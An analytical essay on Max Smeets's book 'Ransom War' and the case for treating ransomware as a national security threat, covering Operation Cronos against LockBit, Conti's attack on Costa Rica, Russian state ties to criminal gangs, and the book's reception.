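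Police used LockBit's seized site to cast doubt on the gang's promises to delete data, according to Trend Micro. They had found that LockBit did not routinely delete a victim's data after receiving a ransom. They also revealed that LockBit had lied about expelling the affiliate behind an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, for which it had apologised and given the hospital a free key. The affiliate stayed, built 127 more attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and received several ransoms.

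Affiliates had to trust LockBit too, because it knew who they were and they relied on it for keys. Police listed the affiliates on the leak site, showing that LockBit could not keep them anonymous. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes this as a deliberate attempt to break up the business. LockBit's administrator had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. In May 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him.

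Smeets argues that a gang can replace its servers more easily than its reputation, and Phipps and Nurse likewise recommend undermining gangs' brands. As evidence, Smeets notes that 80 LockBit affiliates received ransoms between May 2022 and February 2024, while LockBit 4.0 received only eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the first counts affiliates, who may each have received several payments, and covers a period about five times as long.

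Gray and colleagues analysed the same LockBit 4.0 leak and counted affiliates, which allows a fairer comparison with the agency's figures.

| Affiliates | LockBit 3.0 | LockBit 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 194 | 75 |
| Built ransomware | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | 80 | 10 |
| Received a ransom, as a share of those who negotiated | 67% | 29% |

The share of negotiating affiliates who received a ransom fell by more than half. Some of the fall may be because the later period was shorter, which gave affiliates less time to finish negotiating. Gray and colleagues report a 4.7-fold fall in the rate of payment, from 54% to 11.5%, but the 54% is a share of affiliates and the 11.5% is a share of victims. Among affiliates who built ransomware, the rate fell from 54% to 19%, or about 2.9-fold.

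They also found 18 payments where Smeets found eight. Only six of the 18 showed a clear split between the affiliate and LockBit in the Bitcoin ledger, so a stricter test would give a lower count. The 18 payments came to $2.46 million, or about $0.6 million a month, and a single ransom made up 86% of the total. SC Media puts LockBit's ransoms from 2020 to 2024 at more than $500 million, or roughly $10 million a month. LockBit's administrator dismissed the leaked system as an insignificant part of the operation, so the gang may have had other income.

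LockBit earned much less after the operation, but its damaged reputation was only one possible reason. It had also lost servers and keys, and police had arrested two affiliates. The sanctions on Khoroshev also gave victims a legal reason to refuse, because an asset freeze generally forbids paying the person it names, and part of each ransom went to his operation.

In late 2025 Smeets called LockBit "a shadow of its former self", but it has been busier since. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* counted 336 posts on the leak site of the gang's next version by 22 August 2026. IntelFusions recorded 26 and 33 claimed victims in two consecutive weeks of June, then between four and ten a week from early August. These posts don't show how many victims paid, and they may not all represent new LockBit attacks, because after Operation Cronos the gang had filled its new leak site with old victims and other gangs'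 attacks.

LockBit is not among the most common attackers in Coveware's cases for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers who work alone are tied for first place with a gang called The Gentlemen, at 6% of cases each. This suggests that criminals can at least attempt extortion without a gang's brand, although Coveware's ranking doesn't measure how often their victims pay.

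## The case for a national security threat, and how the book was received

Extortion is normally a matter for the police. The case for also treating ransomware as a national security threat has three premises: attacks now disrupt services a country depends on, some governments shelter or use the gangs, and ordinary policing can't reach the people responsible.

Smeets argues most directly for the first premise. He writes that in 2022 most meetings of Cobra, the British government's crisis committee, dealt with ransomware rather than other national security emergencies. He also cites Sami Khoury, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, who called cybercrime "the number one cyber threat activity affecting Canadians", and the Swiss National Cybersecurity Centre, which warned that ransomware could pose an "existential threat" to businesses and government agencies.

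The Cobra figure measures how often officials had to coordinate a response, which is only loosely related to how much damage an attack did. It is also a share of meetings, so a few incidents could account for it if Cobra seldom met that year. Khoury was ranking threats by how much they affect Canadians, and he still described the threat from other states as significant.

Better evidence comes from the victims. *Ransomware*, a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that attacks had cost people their jobs and contributed to serious health problems. It also links the cumulative harm to broken supply chains and reduced trust in public services. Individuals suffered more when attackers locked an organisation's systems than when they stole its data. The first premise is therefore strongest for attacks that stop services, such as the one that disrupted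 several London hospitals in 2024, and weaker for gangs that now only steal data.

### Costa Rica

Conti first hit Costa Rica's Finance Ministry on 18 April 2022, according to MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*. The next day, the ministry announced it would postpone the tax filing deadline because its systems were shut down, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case page kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Three weeks later, the Treasury still had no network service and its staff were working by hand.

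The gang reportedly demanded $10 million. Carlos Alvarado Quesada, the outgoing president, said the country would not pay and that the attack was meant to "threaten the stability of the country in a transition situation", according to The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). The attackers also breached other parts of the government, including the labour and science ministries. Conti allegedly published 97% of the 672 GB of data it had taken, according to IAPP's *Ransomware attacks lead to national emergency in Costa Rica*.

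Rodrigo Chaves took office on 8 May and declared a national emergency across the whole public sector the same day. On 16 May, he told the press that Costa Rica was at war with Conti, according to The Verge's *Costa Rican president says country is ‘at war’ with Conti ransomware group*. Tech Newsday's *Costa Rica “At War” With Conti Ransomware Hackers* (2022) counted 27 affected institutions. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025), which hosted a discussion of Smeets's book at Oxford, gives the figure as nearly 30.

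Alvarado's view that the attackers wanted to destabilise the country is based on the timing, three weeks before the handover. But a gang that only wanted money could have picked the same moment, expecting an outgoing government to be distracted or eager to settle. Conti otherwise used double extortion, as it usually did. It applied political pressure by calling on Costa Ricans to protest in the streets, but it wanted them to demand that the government pay. A desire for money is enough to explain all of this, without a foreign government's involvement.

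The Costa Rica case is therefore good evidence that criminals can disable part of a state without any political aim, but it offers little evidence about whether governments use the gangs. Chaves called the hackers "cyber terrorists" and spoke of war, but he also said the emergency decree would let the country respond to the attacks as criminal acts.

Diplomats have faced the same difficulty. Several countries have asked the United Nations to recognise ransomware as an emerging threat to international peace and security. RUSI's *Decoding Emerging Threats*, on a 2023 meeting that Costa Rica co-sponsored, points out that someone must then decide when an incident goes beyond ordinary crime. Costa Rica's case easily qualifies if the test is damage, but probably doesn't if a state must be involved.

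### Ties to the Russian state

A government can tolerate a ransomware gang by leaving it alone, cooperate with it by trading favours, or direct it by choosing its targets. There is strong evidence that Russia tolerates these gangs, but much weaker evidence that it directs them.

*Hand and Glove* (Bund, 2025), a paper for the German research institute SWP, describes a "social contract" between Russia's security agencies and its cybercriminals. The agencies protect the criminals from prosecution and extradition. In return, the criminals avoid Russian targets, stay clear of the state's strategic interests and occasionally carry out a task. Of the cyber incidents that a European database traces to Russia, only 3.6% had a target inside Russia. The equivalent share was more than eight times as high for the United States and nearly fourteen times as high for EU countries. The database relies on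 public reporting, so it may miss some attacks on Russian victims, but the malware also suggests that the criminals avoid Russian targets. Ryuk, for example, often checked a computer's language settings and deleted itself if the system seemed to be Russian.

The main evidence for cooperation is the chats of Conti and of the group behind Trickbot, which shared many members. Bund reports that Trickbot's members had been in contact since at least the spring of 2021 with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, about targeting critics of the regime. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, adds contacts with two other agencies. Professor, one of Conti's managers, gave a list to the GRU, the military intelligence service, to review. He also knew that contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information related to COVID-19.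 He may have been an informant or may have been bribing them to avoid arrest.

Two of Conti's targets would have interested Russian intelligence. Conti supposedly acted for the FSB when it went after members of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources. In July 2020 Conti broke into Academi, the American military contractor formerly called Blackwater, and the Russian government seems to have received files from the break-in. Recorded Future can't tell whether an official ordered the attack or Conti's members acted out of patriotism.

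Recorded Future summarises the leaked messages as showing direct coordination over tasks, but in its discussion of Conti it more fairly calls the evidence anecdotal. It also cites a claim by Chuck, a malware developer, that Bentley was linked to the FSB. Recorded Future takes Bentley to be Vitalii Kovalev, whom German police identify as Conti's leader, Stern. But it also lists Bentley as an alias of another man, Maksim Galochkin, so it is hard to tell which man Chuck meant.

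A clearer case of state direction didn't involve ransomware. In 2014, the FSB recruited Aleksey Belan, a hacker already wanted by the FBI, to break into Yahoo and obtain credentials for at least 500 million email accounts. States also imitate the gangs. In 2017, the GRU released NotPetya, which reused part of an existing ransomware program but left victims no technical way to recover their files. Victims who at first blame criminals may therefore be wrong.

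Other governments have different arrangements. According to Recorded Future's *Ransomware as a State-Sponsored Weapon*, hackers linked to China use ransomware to hide espionage, Iranian groups combine extortion with disruption, and North Korea uses it to raise money for its military and cyber programmes. Bund cites a Virtual Routes report, *Ransomware's New Masters: How States Are Hijacking Cybercrime*. "Hijacking" may be the right word for North Korea, but it is too strong for Conti, which the chats show mostly chose its own victims and kept the money.

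### The limits of policing

German figures support the third premise. Police have arrested nearly 70% of the suspects who have appeared on Germany's federal most wanted list since 1999, but Bund sees little prospect of arrests among the 26 people on it for suspected links to Russian cybercrime. In May 2025, German police announced that Stern, Mango and Bentley were on the EU's most wanted list, under the names Kovalev, Mikhail Tsarev and Galochkin. By October, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against them.

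Even criminals who are caught may not serve their full sentences. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card data on a large scale, had protection from the FSB, and American agents caught him only because he went on holiday to the Maldives in 2014. A court sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but he went free in a prisoner exchange ten years after his capture.

Russia does arrest some cybercriminals. Recorded Future describes raids on services that launder money for gangs and a few short detentions of people connected to Conti and Trickbot. It infers that the state protects those it finds useful and gives up the rest. That is plausible, but Russian police might also have left Conti's leaders alone because they were bribed or didn't want to help Western governments during a war. Recorded Future treats these events as indicators, not proof.

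Police have had more success outside Russia. In 2025, the second phase of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the tools that ransomware gangs rely on, shut down 300 servers and 650 domains. In 2024, authorities detained or searched Conti members in Ukraine. So the premise holds for leaders who stay in Russia, but much less well for their equipment and for colleagues elsewhere.

### Conti's collapse and Black Basta

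Conti abandoned its name by May 2022, about three months after the leak. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives two reasons. The leak destroyed trust among members, whom the war had already divided. Victims also stopped paying because they feared that a ransom would breach sanctions after Conti declared its support for Russia.

The second reason is a legal risk, which LockBit's victims also faced later, and it is separate from the trust paradox. Neither reason fully explains the timing. Stern had gone silent and a manager had sent staff on leave before the leak, so the gang was already in trouble. It also still managed to break into Costa Rica's government seven weeks after the leak.

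Conti's members moved to smaller groups. The best known was Black Basta, which reportedly took more than $100 million in its first year and a half. Tramp, one of Conti's leaders, was in contact with other former members, one of whom told him in September 2024 about being released from custody.

Some members of Black Basta left to start a rival gang, Cactus. In May 2024, an attack on Ascension, a large American hospital chain, disrupted its medical systems, and the hacker responsible wrote to colleagues that "we are pentesters, not murderers". They discussed giving Ascension a free decryption key while still charging for the stolen data, and the gang then banned attacks on hospitals. In February 2025, someone calling himself ExploitWhispers published nearly 200,000 of the gang's messages, saying it had crossed a line by hacking Russian banks. He may have been a patriotic insider or someone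 acting for the state. Black Basta was already faltering when the messages were published, and it then collapsed.

The Cipher Brief concludes that Western governments and companies should spread distrust inside gangs by encouraging leaks and rewarding informers. Conti and Black Basta show that exposure can hurt a gang. But a Ukrainian angered by Russia's invasion leaked Conti's chats, and someone angered by attacks on Russian banks leaked Black Basta's. These leaks don't show whether a government can produce the same effect on purpose, so Operation Cronos against LockBit is the more useful precedent.

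Conti's end also shows that a takedown's success depends on what one measures. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging an operation by its severity, its scope, how long its effects last and how easily the gang can reverse them, and the signal it sends. They separate the effect on one gang from the effect on ransomware as a whole, and warn against mistaking publicity for impact. By these standards, the leak did severe and lasting damage to Conti as an organisation but far less to ransomware as a whole, since experienced people were soon working under other names.

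The overall number of attacks is not encouraging either. Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds* (2026) reports that the security company Emsisoft counted more than 8,000 claimed victims on leak sites in 2025. The rise of over 50% took place over the two years since 2023, not in 2025 alone as the headline suggests. Some of the increase could also reflect more victims refusing to pay.

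### Smeets's proposals and the objections

Smeets proposes a code of ethics for reporting and policies that undermine victims' trust in gangs. He also wants governments to address every stage of an attack. In *The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It*, Smeets (2025) divides a gang's work into 11 stages and examines what governments have done to disrupt each one. He calls for stronger national strategies and closer international cooperation. This approach is attractive because a gang needs suppliers and services at many points, and some of them are easier to reach than its leaders.

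One objection is that calling a crime a security threat invites unsuitable military responses. Seppanen and MacColl (2025), in *The Forgotten War*, agree with Smeets that scholars of cyber conflict have neglected ransomware, but they doubt that ideas developed for rival states apply to criminals. American strategy aims to disrupt gangs so persistently that ransomware stops being profitable. This resembles "persistent engagement", a doctrine of continually contesting other states' hackers. The theory behind that doctrine assumes that rivals settle into tacit limits on what they do to each other, but ransomware gangs have attacked hospitals and pipelines with little regard for such limits.

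Seppanen and MacColl also worry about side effects, citing Europol's finding that after police damaged the reputations of ransomware-as-a-service groups, leading affiliates relied less on the groups and formed looser partnerships that are harder to trace. Smeets favours attacking gangs' reputations, so this is a drawback of his own approach. Such attacks can still help, because an affiliate who works without a core group has to find or build his own tools, but the gain may be smaller than it appears when a gang disappears.

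Google's *Cybercrime Multifaceted National Security Threat* accepts that cybercrime is a national security threat but argues that tackling its roots needs "fundamentally different solutions" from those used against states. That seems right, because the scale of the harm can justify more money, intelligence and ministers' attention without making the armed forces the right people to respond. Police have led most of the operations against ransomware criminals, and the FBI said it carried out more than 30 in 2024. Bund recommends responses that work without first proving a government's involvement, which would avoid much of the argument about whether governments direct the criminals.

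One such response is to sanction suppliers. In July 2026, the United States, in coordination with Britain, sanctioned a provider of private internet connections, its administrator and a man who sold tools for disguising malware, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). European police had taken down the provider's infrastructure in May. In another operation, announced on 12 November, Danish police and their partners cut off a route to new victims by removing Gootloader malware from 681 websites, according to Teige's *Denmark Hits a Ransomware Network* (2026).

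Virtual Routes, the organisation Smeets co-directs, keeps a public tracker of such countermeasures. Its *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) describes an update with 24 new entries, 20 of them for July to September. The latest is an operation against the gang KillSec on 30 September. Governments are clearly active, but the number of entries doesn't measure whether victims are safer.

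International cooperation looks weaker. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States launched in 2021, has grown to 76 countries and organisations. Pérez-Alonso (2026) notes in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* that the initiative's October 2026 summit in Singapore, unlike earlier ones, ended without a joint statement. Members may still be sharing information privately, but the summit gave little public sign of the closer cooperation that Smeets wants.

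### Reception

Reviewers have mostly liked the book. Kirkus Reviews called it "a sober exploration of an ongoing high-tech extortion racket" and praised its detailed portrait of Conti. Its main complaint was that some of the technical language would be too difficult for an average computer user. It said the book suited business students and executives responsible for security, and warned readers not to expect tales of police triumphs. James Farwell, in *Book Review* (US Army War College Press, April 2026), found the book well written, with relevant examples and concrete arguments.

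The warmest praise for *Ransom War* comes from endorsements on its publisher Hurst's page for the book. Gabriella Coleman, a Harvard anthropologist who has written about hackers, calls it a "persuasive sociological analysis" that dispels myths spread by the media. The journalist Kim Zetter calls it "an invaluable source" for understanding the threat. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these carry less weight than the reviews.

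Policy specialists have also taken an interest. Smeets discussed the book at Oxford with Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in London with James Babbage of the National Crime Agency, previously the first commander of the National Cyber Force. Lawfare interviewed him in June 2025 on topics including how governments use ransomware operators for their own ends. Before the book came out, Seppanen and MacColl named it as one of only two exceptions to the neglect of ransomware in cyber conflict research. MacColl works with Smeets at Virtual Routes, so that judgement isn't independent.

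There are few critical reviews of the book, and no full academic assessment of its argument yet. Most of the published praise is for Smeets's account of how gangs operate. The claim in his subtitle, that cybercrime has become a threat to national security, has received much less scrutiny.
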